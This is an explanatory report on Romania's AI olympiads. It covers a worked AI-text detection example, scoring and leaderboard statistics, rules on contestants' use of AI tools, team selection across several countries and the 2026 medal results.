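*awesome ioai tasks*, a community list of olympiad problems on GitHub, briefly describes the Romanian problems from 2025. In the county round, students made predictions from tables. At the national stage, one problem was to classify Byzantine musical notation and another was to detect whether a human or an AI had written a text. For 2026, the list has only links to ONIA's website and practice platform.

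The text problem combines several topics from the syllabus. The list doesn't give the dataset's size or metric, so the figures below are illustrative. PAN, which organises competitions in analysing writing style and identifying authors, describes a very similar task for researchers in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025), with submissions due the same month. It warned that some texts might be disguised to make detection harder and supplied an SVM as one of the baselines.

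Suppose that the organisers provide 2,000 labelled texts, half by people and half by AI, and 1,000 unlabelled texts as the hidden test set.

The contestant first checks the data, removing empty and duplicate texts and then looking for accidental clues. If every human text ends with a line break and no AI text does, a model could score 100% in training without learning anything about writing. The clue might be missing from the test set, so removing it is safer.

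The contestant trains the model on 1,600 texts and keeps 400, half by people and half by AI, for validation, which means checking the model on examples it has not seen. If people and AI wrote about the same subjects, all texts on one subject should be kept together, in either the training set or the validation set. Otherwise the model could do well in validation by recognising subjects instead of style.

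**The contestant has to turn the texts into numbers.** TF-IDF is a good start, but the formula matters here. The basic version gives a weight of 0 to words that appear in every text. Those words are often useless for identifying a subject, but how often a writer uses "and" or "but" can reveal a style. The scikit-learn version keeps these words. The contestant can also apply TF-IDF to short sequences of characters, which capture punctuation and word endings.

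**Contestants can train a simple model.** Logistic regression is quick to train and easy to inspect. Suppose it has learned a weight of 1.2 for "furthermore" and a constant of −0.1, with AI as label 1. If the word's TF-IDF value in a text is 1.39 and no other word affects the result, the sum is 1.2 × 1.39 − 0.1 = 1.57, which corresponds to an 83% predicted probability that an AI wrote the text. Looking at the largest weights is also a good way to find accidental clues that the first check missed.

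**Measure the errors.** Suppose that the results on the 400 validation texts are:

| | Predicted AI | Predicted human |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 170 | 30 |
| Written by a human | 20 | 180 |

The accuracy is 350 / 400 = 87.5%. Precision, the share of texts marked as AI that AI wrote, is 170 / 190 = 89%. Recall, the share of AI texts that the model finds, is 170 / 200 = 85%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, here 0.87. PAN used F1 along with the rates of both types of error, which here are 10% for human texts and 15% for AI texts.

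The contestant can change the balance between the two kinds of error by moving the threshold. If the model labels a text as AI only above 70% instead of 50%, it will mislabel fewer human texts but miss more AI texts. The best threshold depends on the contest's metric.

The next step is to adapt a stronger, pretrained language model, such as BERT, and compare its results with the earlier model's on the same 400 texts. Averaging the two models' probabilities may work better than using either model alone, because one relies on individual words and the other also uses context.

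With 400 texts and an accuracy of 87.5%, the typical random error is about 1.7 percentage points, so a gain of one point (four texts) may be luck. Cross-validation gives a more reliable estimate. The contestant divides all 2,000 texts into five parts and trains five times, each time keeping a different part for validation. Because every text is used once for validation, the typical random error falls to about 0.7 points.

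After choosing the model and threshold, the contestant retrains the model on all 2,000 training texts and submits predictions for the 1,000 test texts. The main remaining risk is that the test set contains texts from AI systems absent from the training data. If the organisers say which system wrote each training text, the contestant can leave one system out of training and see how well the model detects that system's texts.

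The music problem would need different preparation. A contestant would probably start with a pretrained image model and adapt it to the signs. They could reasonably make more training images by slightly rotating the originals or changing their brightness. Mirroring would be risky because a reversed sign might mean something different or nothing.

### How the syllabus compares with IOAI's

The IOAI (2025) syllabus for the 2026 olympiad has the same core of Python, regression, decision trees, SVMs, ensembles, clustering and neural networks, but the two syllabuses otherwise differ considerably.

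| Topic | Proposed Romanian syllabus | IOAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search (A*, minimax) | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Grades 11–12 | No |
| Naive Bayes | Yes | No |
| Recurrent networks | Yes | No |
| Attention and transformers | Not listed | Yes |
| Finding and outlining objects in images | Not listed | Yes |
| Generating images | Not listed | Yes |
| Audio | Not listed | Yes |
| Metrics and cross-validation | Not listed | Yes |

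A "no" for IOAI is firm, because IOAI excludes every topic it does not list. The Romanian proposal has no such rule, and broad headings such as "image processing" could cover more than they appear to.

The most important gap is the **transformer**, the type of network behind modern language models. Its central part is attention, which lets the model use information from other words when it interprets a word. In "the bank raised its rates", the word "rates" helps show that "bank" means a financial institution. The model scores the other words for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two words, scores of 2 and 0 would become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The model then combines information from the words in those proportions.

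Under the Romanian proposal, a student could use a pretrained transformer without knowing how it works. IOAI requires both theory and practice for text and image transformers. The proposal also includes older recurrent networks, which introduce the problem of understanding words in context but are no substitute for studying transformers.

The absence of metrics and cross-validation is less serious, and may be an oversight, because students can hardly solve the practice problems without learning to measure their results.

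Unlike the Romanian drafters, IOAI also specifies how well contestants must know each topic, marking it as theory, practice or both. Students only need to know when and how to use the Adam optimizer, for example, but for backpropagation they must also understand how it works. For theory, IOAI recommends breadth over depth. It also names the Python libraries, including scikit-learn and, for neural networks, PyTorch. IOAI says contestants at the 2025 olympiad could use only the packages already installed.

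IOAI seems to depend heavily on computer vision, judging by the names of the 2025 tasks, which include chicken counting, matching restroom icons and authenticating antique paintings. A student who knew only the Romanian topics would have some of the necessary tools, such as convolutional networks and pretrained models, but would need more practice with specialised vision methods. The 2025 Romanian training camp covered some of the missing material, including transformers for images.

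The Romanian topics that IOAI excludes may be more useful in IAIO's theory exam. This is a further reason to connect the syllabus with ROAI, which selects for IAIO. The reason is slight because Hungary's olympiad also covers reinforcement learning, according to *awesome ioai tasks*, even though it selects for IOAI as well as the other two contests.

### Where students learn the material

Students learn much of this outside school. Emil-Andrei Burloi, who won a gold medal at EUROAI, told the news site HotNews that schools do not teach AI and that he began alone with online tutorials and articles (reported in Vremea Nouă's *În loc să ne temem de AI*, 2026). He received more structured training only after he qualified for the national squad. He already knew some programming from making video games in middle school, but became interested in AI at the start of high school. He was in tenth grade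 in November 2026, so he probably went from beginner to gold medallist in less than a year.

He said that many other contestants had started in the same way and that there were plenty of good resources online. But Lorena Danțoș, a silver medallist at the 2025 national olympiad, said in a comment that IOAI reprinted that "reliable resources are hard to find" because AI is so new as a school subject. Both can be true, since a beginner may find many tutorials without knowing which to trust. By 2025, former IOAI contestants had made introductory videos for Romanian students, and the proposed syllabus lists topics for later beginners to look for.

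## How are solutions scored, and can contestants use AI tools?

Nitro AI Judge automatically scores a model's predictions on a hidden test set and converts the result into points out of 100. Its exact formula is unknown, but IOAI's is public. The rules on AI tools differ widely between contests. The proposed Romanian syllabus gives students unrestricted internet access in the first round, while IOAI allowed only one fairly weak chatbot in 2025. The rules for the later rounds of ROAI and ONIA in 2026 are unknown.

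### From upload to points

According to the press release that Agerpres carried, students can register on Nitro AI Judge, test their solutions in real time and practise on an archive of past contests. The release does not describe what they upload. At IOAI, contestants may have to submit code, a trained model, predictions or a combination of these, depending on the task.

Predictions are the simplest submissions to score. In a spam task with 1,000 test messages, for example, the contestant would upload a file with one row per message, giving its number and predicted label. The platform compares the predictions with the correct labels and calculates the metric, so 810 correct predictions would give an accuracy of 0.81. It then converts the metric into points and updates the leaderboard.

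The conversion is necessary because raw results from different tasks are not comparable. An accuracy of 0.81 may be excellent in one task and worse than a trivial solution in another. In some tasks, nobody can get close to 1, for instance because some AI texts look exactly like human ones. According to IOAI, the organisers of the 2025 Romanian olympiad calibrated every task so that contestants could reach 100 points whatever the metric, but the article does not explain how.

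One simple method is to give 0 points for the baseline, 100 for a target, and a proportional number in between:

points = 100 × (score − baseline) / (target − baseline)

For illustration, if points rise linearly from 0 at a baseline accuracy of 0.60 to 100 at a target of 0.90, an accuracy of 0.81 earns 100 × 0.21 / 0.30 = 70 points. Nitro's rule may differ. In this example, each extra 0.01 adds about 3.3 points, although going from 0.88 to 0.89 is usually much harder than going from 0.61 to 0.62.

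IOAI used this formula in 2025, setting the target at either 90% of the score of the scientific committee's near-optimal solution or the best contestant's score, whichever was higher. In the example in the rules, the baseline is 60%, the committee's solution reaches 95% and the best contestant reaches 90%. The target is 90%, since 90% of 95% is 85.5%. A contestant with 85% therefore gets 100 × 25 / 30 = 83.33 points.

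If the best contestant had reached 95% instead, the same 85% would have earned 100 × 25 / 35 = 71.43 points. Everyone except the leader would have lost a seventh of their points on that task. Their order on the task would have stayed the same, but the task would have counted for less in their totals.

With a fixed target, one contestant's success cannot lower another's points, but the organisers have to set the target low enough that someone can reach 100 and high enough that several students don't tie there. The word "calibrated" suggests that Nitro's organisers set their targets in advance, but IOAI's rule would also make 100 points attainable.

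### How precise is a score?

With a different set of 1,000 test messages, the same model would get a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. For an accuracy p on n messages, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With an accuracy of 0.81 on 1,000 messages, the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) = 0.012. That is about 4 points on the illustrative scale, so a model that earned 70 could easily have earned 66 or 74. Halving the error would take four times as many messages.

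A gap of six or seven points between two contestants can still be meaningful, because both are scored on the same test messages, which removes much of the luck. If the set happens to contain many difficult messages, both scores fall. The gap depends only on the messages that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

Suppose the results of two models are:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
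|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 770 | 40 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 170 |

Model A has an accuracy of 0.81 and model B 0.79, a score gap of 6.7 points. If each model were tested on its own 1,000 messages, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.0124² + 0.0129²) = 0.018, or 6 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

On the same 1,000 messages, the two models get identical results on 940 and differ on only 60. The gap between them is 2 points, with a standard error of about √60 / 1,000 = 0.0077, or 0.77 points, so the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 messages would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen less than 2% of the time, so Model A is probably better.

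The comparison is this much more precise because the models mostly fail on the same messages. If their mistakes were unrelated, using the same test set would not make it more precise.

### Why the live leaderboard can mislead

Nitro has a live leaderboard, but IOAI's article on the 2025 Romanian contest does not specify what contestants see on it or which data it uses. According to the article, contestants ask questions privately on the platform, and any answer automatically becomes public so that nobody gets extra information.

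At IOAI in 2025, which ran on a platform called Bohrium, contestants saw their own scores, the baseline's score and the best score so far. They could tell how much improvement was possible, but could not see other contestants' rankings. People outside the hall could follow the whole leaderboard live.

A leaderboard becomes less reliable when contestants submit many times and keep their best result, because some models score above their true accuracy by luck. For example, a contestant might submit 50 models, each with a true accuracy of 0.81, to a leaderboard that uses 1,000 messages. If the models' random errors were independent, the best result would be about 0.838 on average, which earns 79 points instead of 70 without any improvement in the model. In practice, the gain is usually smaller because one person's models tend to make similar mistakes.

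This is a form of overfitting, in which a solution fits one set of data better than new data. Contestants can also do it on purpose. In a task with two possible labels, they can change one prediction and submit again. If the accuracy rises by 0.001, the new label is correct, and if it falls, the old one was, so each submission reveals one hidden answer. IOAI's 2025 rules also promised feedback on "each test case", which could have revealed answers faster if a test case meant an individual item.

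The usual remedy is to keep two hidden sets. One, often called the validation set, is used for the leaderboard. The other is used for the final score and gives no feedback during the contest. The lucky model above should drop to about 70 points on the final set, and any answers extracted from the leaderboard would be useless there. Contestants can still pick the wrong model by trusting the leaderboard too much, but they gain no advantage by doing so.

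IOAI used this system in 2025, and team leaders received the final scores on paper after the contest. It is unknown whether the Romanian contests on Nitro also used a separate final set. If they didn't, a limit on submissions would have reduced the problem but not removed it.

NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes a model that an NVIDIA team entered in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The model answered olympiad mathematics questions. Its score on the public data stopped improving in the final days, but it came first on the unseen questions, with 34 out of 50 correct. With only 50 questions, that score has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, or more than three questions, so a final test set should be large as well as hidden.

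### Which AI tools may contestants use?

| Contest | Internet | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Local stage (proposed syllabus) | Unrestricted | No separate rule |
| Later Romanian stages (proposed syllabus) | Not specified | Not specified |
| IOAI 2025 | A few approved websites | GPT-4o-mini only |
| IOAI 2026 | Restricted, details unknown | Details unknown |

The syllabus that Edupedu published mentions internet access only once, in a sentence that allows it without restriction at the local stage. It does not mention chatbots, but unrestricted access would include them unless another rule banned them. ROAI's local round was open for just over two weeks, so the organisers probably did not supervise every contestant.

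The sentence covers only the local stage, so the drafters probably intended to restrict access from the county round onwards. This is an inference, as no confirmed rule on AI assistants is available for the county or national stages of ROAI or ONIA in 2026.

For EUROAI, the press release states that contestants had to design, train and optimise their own models instead of using existing models or ready-made solutions. This rule covers what contestants submitted. A student could follow it and still ask a chatbot to find an error in the code, so the release does not make clear whether chatbots were allowed.

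IOAI's 2025 rules are much more detailed. Contestants could use GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, through the contest platform. Each query could have at most 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. The rules prohibited all other chatbots and coding assistants. They also prohibited connecting a program to an outside AI service unless the task allowed it.

The organisers had planned to offer a stronger model. In May, IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) offered contestants ChatGPT 4o for improving code, finding bugs and asking questions. It excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and anything more advanced as "too powerful for the educational objectives" of the olympiad. By August, the rules listed only the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with no reason given for the change.

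In May the organisers also explained their other restrictions:

- They left out software that chooses and tunes models automatically, because it would do much of the work that the contest is supposed to teach.
- They removed GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites where programmers share code, mainly so that students could not bring in code they had written for the home problems.
- They turned down a request for access to research papers, partly because some contain code and partly because contestants would not have time to read them properly.

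The remaining websites were mostly documentation for the permitted Python libraries, plus a translation site. Contestants could not log in to these websites or post questions on them.

These rules may not have applied in Astana. In a June 2026 presentation, IOAI said that a technical appendix to the 2026 rules covers language models, allowed websites and evaluation limits. The olympiad therefore still regulated AI tools, but IOAI did not name the permitted models in the presentation.

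To enforce the restrictions, organisers in Beijing monitored contestants' screens in real time and recorded them. IOAI's board has endorsed LateranAI, a company that makes software for supervising contests, though this does not mean that IOAI used the software in Astana. According to IOAI, one of the company's founders is Wang Zerui, who won gold for Singapore at the first olympiad and silver at the second.

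Another option is to hold an online contest at supervised local sites, as the first Asia-Pacific AI olympiad did in June 2026. The Philippine team worked for six hours at a university in Manila, with independent invigilators present throughout (AlphaGalileo, *Team Philippines wins gold, places 6th overall at first Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad*). This costs more than letting students work at home, but it makes a ban on chatbots much easier to enforce.

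### How well can AI systems solve these tasks?

The most direct test so far was the AI Model Track at IOAI 2026, where AI systems worked on the same problems as the students. Under the IOAI (2026) rules, each system had six hours to solve three problems on each of two days, with up to 50 submissions per problem. People could start a system and restart a failed service, but they could not correct or improve its work.

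No results from the track appear to be public as of early December 2026, although the timetable in the rules pointed to an announcement around late September. Even a full leaderboard would be of limited use for comparing AI systems with students, because the rules provide for publishing only each system's percentile among the AI entrants and leave any comparison with students to IOAI. According to IOAI, organisations could see their percentiles before deciding whether to appear under a pseudonym, so a company with a poor result could keep its name off the leaderboard.

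The next best evidence comes from MLE-Bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle contests that OpenAI assembled to test AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), the agent must do everything from preparing the data to producing a valid submission. The benchmark then applies Kaggle's medal thresholds, so it compares agents with the people who entered the original contests.

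*The FM Agent* (2025) reports that one such agent produced valid submissions in 96.89% of the tasks and beat more than half of the human submissions in 51.56%. These results are from October 2025, so they are weak evidence of the limits of current systems. They may also overstate how well that agent would do on new problems, since *AutoMind* (2025) points out that most of the contests took place before 2023, and the models had probably encountered them in training. New olympiad problems avoid this difficulty, but models may have trained on old ones from Nitro's public archive.

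Results from 2026 vary greatly by task. *AcademiClaw* (2026) tested agents on challenges set by students. In one, agents had to program a method for speeding up language models by producing a quick draft and having the main model check it. Claude Opus scored 89 and Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model from the same company, scored 66. But when agents had to solve all five problems from the 2025 International Linguistics Olympiad, the average was 17.3, the lowest of any task in the set. Neither task involves training a model on a contest dataset, so these scores are only indirect evidence about ROAI.

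A more recent comparison comes from mathematics. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reported that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. An investor gave the problems to four other leading models and reported that all four got full marks.

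A machine learning contest requires different skills, such as planning experiments and using limited computing time well. But it suits agents because each submission receives an automatic score, so an agent can try an idea, measure the result and try again without a person's help. There are no published results for the Romanian problems, but given the results in mathematics and on older Kaggle contests, organisers should assume that a current agent could do well on many first-round problems.

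### What can an open online round still measure?

If students can use any tool at home, their scores reflect both the tools and their own ability. Opus and Sonnet scored 23 points apart on the *AcademiClaw* task. That is only one task, but a gap like this could let a student who pays for a better model overtake one who knows more. A high score is evidence that a student can get a problem solved, which is a useful skill, but weak evidence that the student understands the solution.

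A student who learned from a chatbot in the first round would be better prepared for a supervised exam without AI tools than one who only copied its code. Burloi, the EUROAI gold medallist, made a similar point about homework. *În loc să ne temem de AI, mai bine să găsim modalități* (Mărăcine, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is smart to use AI to understand something better or for inspiration, but not to let it think for you.

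An open round can still work as an introduction and a first filter, depending on how the organisers use the scores. Suppose 500 students enter and 100 of them let an agent do all the work, scoring close to 100 points. If only the best 150 go through, those 100 students could take two-thirds of the places. If everyone with at least 50 points goes through, the students who used agents take no one else's place and still have to pass a supervised exam later.

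If the scoring target depends on the best submission, as at IOAI, one excellent solution by an AI agent lowers the points of everyone who worked without an agent, and some of them could drop below the pass mark. A fixed target prevents this.

Organisers can also check how contestants reached their results. OpenAI did this in Parameter Golf, an open machine learning contest that allowed AI agents, by independently reproducing every submission on the record leaderboard. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that agents made it harder to review submissions, score them and decide who deserved credit. Reproducing a result proves that the code works, but not who wrote it. In a school olympiad, asking students to explain their own code in a short conversation would test their understanding better, though it would take a lot of time with hundreds of entrants.

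OpenAI still found Parameter Golf useful for identifying talented people, one of its aims. But that contest was open-ended and rewarded persistence and original ideas. Students have much less chance to show either on a short first-round problem with a well-known solution.

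## How do students get from the first round to an international team?

Students qualify through two or three rounds, train with a national squad and then sit selection exams for the team. In 2025 the organisers chose eight students for IOAI from more than 400, after three exams at a camp in June. ROAI and ONIA followed the same general pattern in 2026, but their squad sizes and rules for combining exam scores are unknown.

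### The two paths in 2026

| | ROAI | ONIA |
|---|---|---|
| Local round | 31 January–15 February, 534 registrations | None described |
| County round | At partner centres, dates unknown | Dates unknown |
| National stage | April | 17–20 April |
| Squad training | Camp at Tudor Vianu, dates unknown | Place and dates unknown |
| Teams | EUROAI 2026 (eight students), IAIO 2027 (up to four) | IOAI 2026 (eight students) |

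Most of what is known about the ROAI path comes from a plan that the University of Bucharest published before the county round. Under that plan, the Tudor Vianu National College of Computer Science would host a training camp, after which the organisers would choose the teams for both EUROAI and the next IAIO, in Vietnam. The camp must have fallen between the national stage in April and the opening of EUROAI on 14 July. A EUROAI press release carried by Agerpres confirms that the team of eight qualified through the ROAI stages. It is unknown who will go to Vietnam.

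HRIA describes three stages for ONIA: county, national and team selection. The best students from the national stage moved on to "national training teams", which seems to translate the Romanian word *loturi* (squads).

Squad sizes are hard to find because Romanians also use the word *lot* for the final team. The press release on EUROAI uses it for the eight students who competed in Cluj, and Tribuna Învățământului uses it for the four who went to Ljubljana. Neither number shows how many students trained together beforehand.

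The proposed syllabus that Edupedu published provides for two levels of selection exam, one for the squad and another for the teams. ONIA ranks each grade separately, and if ninth-graders and twelfth-graders solve different problems, their scores do not show who is better. The organisers could reserve squad places for each grade, or they could give the best students from every grade the same exam. The squad exams in the syllabus cover the topics of all four grades, which suggests a common exam.

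A student could be on both international teams. Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the IOAI team, and two of its members, Darius-Adrian Dobre and Iulian Nistor, also competed at EUROAI. The two teams' 16 places were therefore filled by 14 students. Dobre and Nistor may have had to prepare for both olympiads at once, because IOAI teams could start preparing for the robot challenge on 10 July, four days before EUROAI opened.

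Miron Radu of Alexandru Ioan Cuza University and Ciprian Păduraru of the University of Bucharest coordinated the EUROAI team. According to Bursa, Robert Mihai Colca, a doctoral student at the West University of Timișoara, and Mihai Nan, a trainer of the 2025 team, coordinated preparation for IOAI.

The missing details about ONIA should be in its own regulation. Under the norms of the Romanian Ministry of Education and Research (2025), such regulations are to appear on the websites of the ministry and the school inspectorates. If ROAI was not on the ministry's list, its organisers were free to set their own selection rules.

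### From 400 students to eight in 2025

The single olympiad of 2025 is the best documented case. IOAI describes three steps:

1. More than 400 students competed in the county round on 29 April.
2. About 150 of them went to the national stage in Bucharest on 16–19 May.
3. A training and selection camp followed on 17–24 June, with three five-hour exams. The top eight students went to IOAI in Beijing.

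About 37% of the students in the county round reached the national stage (150 of more than 400), and about 5% of those finalists made the team (8 of 150). Overall, slightly less than 2% of the students who started made the team. IOAI does not give the number who attended the camp, so it is impossible to tell how much of the selection took place in May and how much in June.

The county round was fairly lenient, which makes sense for a first exam. A student with a real chance of finishing in the top eight would normally place far above 150th, so even a bad day would rarely eliminate them. Cutting directly from 400 students to 20 would have been much riskier.

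The whole selection took eight weeks. At the camp, professors from across Romania taught advanced topics, including adapting language models, combining different kinds of data such as text and images, and logical reasoning. Three exams in eight days left at most five full days for teaching, and fewer if students travelled on the first and last days. The team then had more than five weeks before the olympiad opened on 2 August.

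The IAIO team of February 2026 may have been chosen at the same camp or at a separate event. Tribuna Învățământului reports that the team's final selection stage took place at Politehnica but gives no date.

In 2026, ROAI's local round opened almost three months earlier in the year than the county round did in 2025. This left more time between rounds, although the first international contest was also earlier, in July instead of August.

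### Why 534 registrations cannot be compared with 400 contestants

ROAI had 400 competitors in 2025 and 534 sign-ups in 2026. These figures don't show that interest grew by a third, because some people who sign up for an online round never submit a solution.

ROAI's first round had more contestants than the 2025 county round only if more than about 75% of the registered students (400 of 534) submitted something. The organisers have not published that share. The press release on EUROAI mentions only "hundreds" of students who solved problems during the selection, which could mean more or less than 75%.

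The rounds also differed. The 534 students registered for a local round that stayed open for 16 days, whereas the 400 took part in a county round on a single day. The closest comparison for the 2025 figure would be the number of contestants in ROAI's county round, which is unknown.

Even that would not measure interest nationwide, because Romania had two AI olympiads in 2026. Adding ROAI's contestants to ONIA's would count students such as Dobre and Nistor twice, and using only one figure would leave out students who entered only the other contest.

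For the same reasons, 8 / 534 = 1.5% should not be compared with the 2% selection rate for 2025. If many of the registered students never took part, the 1.5% makes the contest look harder than it was. It also leaves out the places on the IAIO team, for which the same students were competing.

### What several exams add to one

A student's result on a single exam depends partly on luck. One student may recognise a problem from practice, while another loses an hour to a bug or picks a model that trains too slowly. Over several exams, good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

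The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Take two students who would average 70 and 65 points over a very large number of exams. In any one exam, luck typically moves each student's score by 10 points up or down. If the luck in one exam has nothing to do with the luck in the next, the typical error of a student's average over n exams is:

10 / √n

That is 10 points for one exam and 5.8 for three. The gap between the two students has a larger error, by a factor of √2, because both of them can be lucky or unlucky. Assuming that luck follows the usual bell curve, the weaker student finishes ahead this often:

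| Number of exams | Typical error of the gap | Chance that the weaker student finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 points | 36% |
| 2 | 10.0 points | 31% |
| 3 | 8.2 points | 27% |
| 5 | 6.3 points | 21% |

Three exams help, but they still leave a lot to chance when two students are only five points apart. The eighth and ninth students in a ranking are often that close, so the last place on a team is partly a matter of luck. Several exams are much better at preventing big mistakes. If the two students were 20 points apart, the chance of picking the wrong one would fall from 8% with one exam to less than 1% with three.

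The other benefit is **coverage**. The 2025 exams tested language processing, computer vision and theory. These illustrative scores show why that matters:

| | Language | Vision | Theory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 95 | 60 | 55 | 210 |
| Student B | 80 | 75 | 75 | 230 |

Student A would have beaten student B in a single exam on language, although B is better in the other two fields. IOAI's problems involve both text and images, so B is probably the safer choice for the team.

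However, because each exam covers a different field, each field is tested only once. The total is more reliable than any one result, but a student who is good at computer vision and has a bad day in the vision exam gets no second chance to show that skill.

The theory exam was closer to what IAIO tests than to IOAI's practical problems. But theory can help in practical work, for example when a student has to figure out why a model is not learning.

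### How to combine the scores

IOAI's account of the 2025 selection does not explain how the organisers combined the three exams, or whether results from the national stage counted too. The simplest rule is to add the scores. Romania's junior mathematics selection works this way, according to a results table from SSMR, the Romanian mathematical society. The first four students had these scores in five exams:

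| Place | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 | Exam 4 | Exam 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 26 | 27 | 22 | 141 |
| 2 | 26 | 26 | 19 | 22 | 10 | 103 |
| 3 | 24 | 31 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 101 |
| 4 | 21 | 22 | 19 | 17 | 11 | 90 |

The student in second place scored only 10 in the last exam, the lowest of the four. That student still made the team, but the low score nearly lost them second place. The leader came first in every exam and would have won under any sensible rule.

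When exam scores are added together, the exam with the widest spread of scores has the most influence on the ranking. Suppose that scores typically differ from the average by 20 points in a language exam but by only 5 in a theory exam. One student scores 20 points above average in language and 5 below in theory, for a total of +15. Another scores 20 below in language and 5 above in theory, for a total of −15. Relative to the typical spread, each student is as strong in one exam as they are weak in the other, yet the first finishes 30 points ahead.

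Organisers can give the exams equal influence by dividing each student's distance from the average by the typical spread in that exam. Both students would then score 1 − 1 = 0. Making 100 points attainable in every task, as the 2025 organisers did, does not equalise the exams' influence, because two exams with the same maximum can have very different spreads.

The weights matter especially for ROAI because it planned to choose two teams after one camp. The organisers could rank students twice using the same exams, counting theory more heavily for the IAIO team. It is unknown whether they did.

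### How Bulgaria, Poland and Moldova choose their teams

**Bulgaria** has published the kind of detail that is missing for Romania. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Регламент за организирането и провеждането на Националното състезание по изкуствен интелект*, the regulation for its 2025–26 national AI competition, sets out every step:

- The first round is online and lasts two hours. It tests theory and practical skills, and up to 120 students go through.
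- In the national round, students have six hours for three practical tasks worth 100 points each. All grades compete in one ranking.
- The top 16 form the squad, along with anyone tied for 16th place. They train for up to 15 days and sit two selection exams.
- The eight students with the highest combined scores in those exams make the IOAI team. If there is a tie for eighth place, the student with the better result in the national round gets it.

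The team then trains for up to ten more days. If a student withdraws from the squad or the team, the next student in the ranking takes their place.

The two-hour round favours quick recall and broad knowledge, so a slow but thorough student could be eliminated before reaching a long practical task. The national round is the most selective stage. If 120 students take part and there is no tie, only 13% of them join the squad, based on a single exam. Half of the squad then makes the team. Students cannot make up for a bad day in the national round, but those who join the squad have two exams in which to recover.

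Bulgaria also relies on human markers. Two people mark each solution independently. If their marks differ by no more than 10% of the maximum, the final mark is the average; otherwise, a third person decides. For example, marks of 70 and 78 out of 100 would give 74. Human markers can reward a good idea that an automatic metric would miss, but they take more work and sometimes disagree. Students cannot appeal, unlike in Romania's official olympiads. To limit conflicts of interest, members of the national commission may not coach students for competitions if the students pay for it.

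**Poland** gives students more time than Romania does. According to the University of Wrocław's *3rd Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, the 2026 contest started with a remote stage. The organisers then expected 138 students at regional stages in Kraków, Poznań, Warsaw and Wrocław on 14–15 March, before teams were chosen for IOAI. The regional contest ran from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on both days, which gave students up to 14 hours, compared with five at Romania's 2025 national stage.

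A long contest rewards patience and careful experiments because students have time to train several models, study the errors and come back the next morning with a better idea. They can also recover from a bug that would ruin a two-hour exam. Holding the stage in four cities reduces travel, but the organisers need staff and computers in each city.

Krzysztof Rojek, a tenth grader on Poland's 2025 team, won the individual contest in Beijing. One student's result is weak evidence about a selection system, but it is a good argument against keeping younger students out of the final exams.

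**Moldova** chose a very different design for its first national olympiad in 2026. The contest is also called ONIA, in the same language, so it is easy to confuse with Romania's. According to Moldova Live's *Moldova is organizing, for the first time, the National Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, each team has a teacher and up to two students aged 16 to 19, and builds an AI project that addresses a problem in its community or the environment. Teams had mentoring from January to May, submitted their projects in May and were to present them in June to a jury of AI experts, professors and people from industry. The winners were to represent Moldova internationally, and the top two teams were to receive intensive training first.

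This design rewards students who can find a worthwhile problem, collect data, work together for months and explain the result. Exams with ready-made data barely test these skills. But a jury may struggle to tell how much of the work came from teachers and mentors, and a good presentation can hide a weak model. The projects are also poor practice for IOAI's Individual Contest, where students work alone on set problems. The intensive training could partly make up for this lack of practice.

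Moldova's three contestants at IOAI in August, all from one school near Chișinău, each won a medal, according to Radio Moldova's *Moldovan students win three medals at the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*. The three could have come from two project teams, but the report does not explain how Moldova picked them, so their medals are not evidence that projects are a good way to choose contestants for an exam.

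## How did the Romanian teams do in 2026?

Romanian students won 19 medals (four gold, ten silver and five bronze) at the three international AI olympiads of 2026. The ROAI team won eight at EUROAI in July, and the ONIA team won eight at IOAI in August. The team at IAIO in February won the other three, but it had qualified through the single olympiad of 2025, so its medals are not evidence about either April contest.

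| Olympiad | Route to the team | Students | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOAI, August 2025 | Single 2025 olympiad | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| IAIO, February 2026 | Single 2025 olympiad | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| EUROAI, July 2026 | ROAI 2026 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| IOAI, August 2026 | ONIA 2026 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The EUROAI medals come with a complication. Romania took part as a guest delegation, which changed the official ranking.

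### IAIO in February

David Tache from Brașov won silver in Ljubljana, and Alexandru-Dumitru Ardelean from Oradea and Rareș-Ștefan Stanciu from Constanța won bronze. Alexandru Lensu from Focșani came 57th, according to the University of Bucharest, nine places below the last of the 48 medallists. IRCAI reported 14 honourable mentions. If those went to the next 14 contestants, Lensu received one, but the university does not mention it.

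About half of the contestants won a medal, so three out of four is a good result. Vietnam did slightly better with two silvers and a bronze, according to VOV's *Vietnam to host International AI Olympiad 2027 for first time* (2026).

None of the four Romanians had competed at IOAI in Beijing in August 2025, although both teams came from the same national olympiad. The organisers may have reserved the IAIO places for students who had not been picked for Beijing, or some of the Beijing team may have finished school. Either way, the four were probably not the 2025 olympiad's four strongest students.

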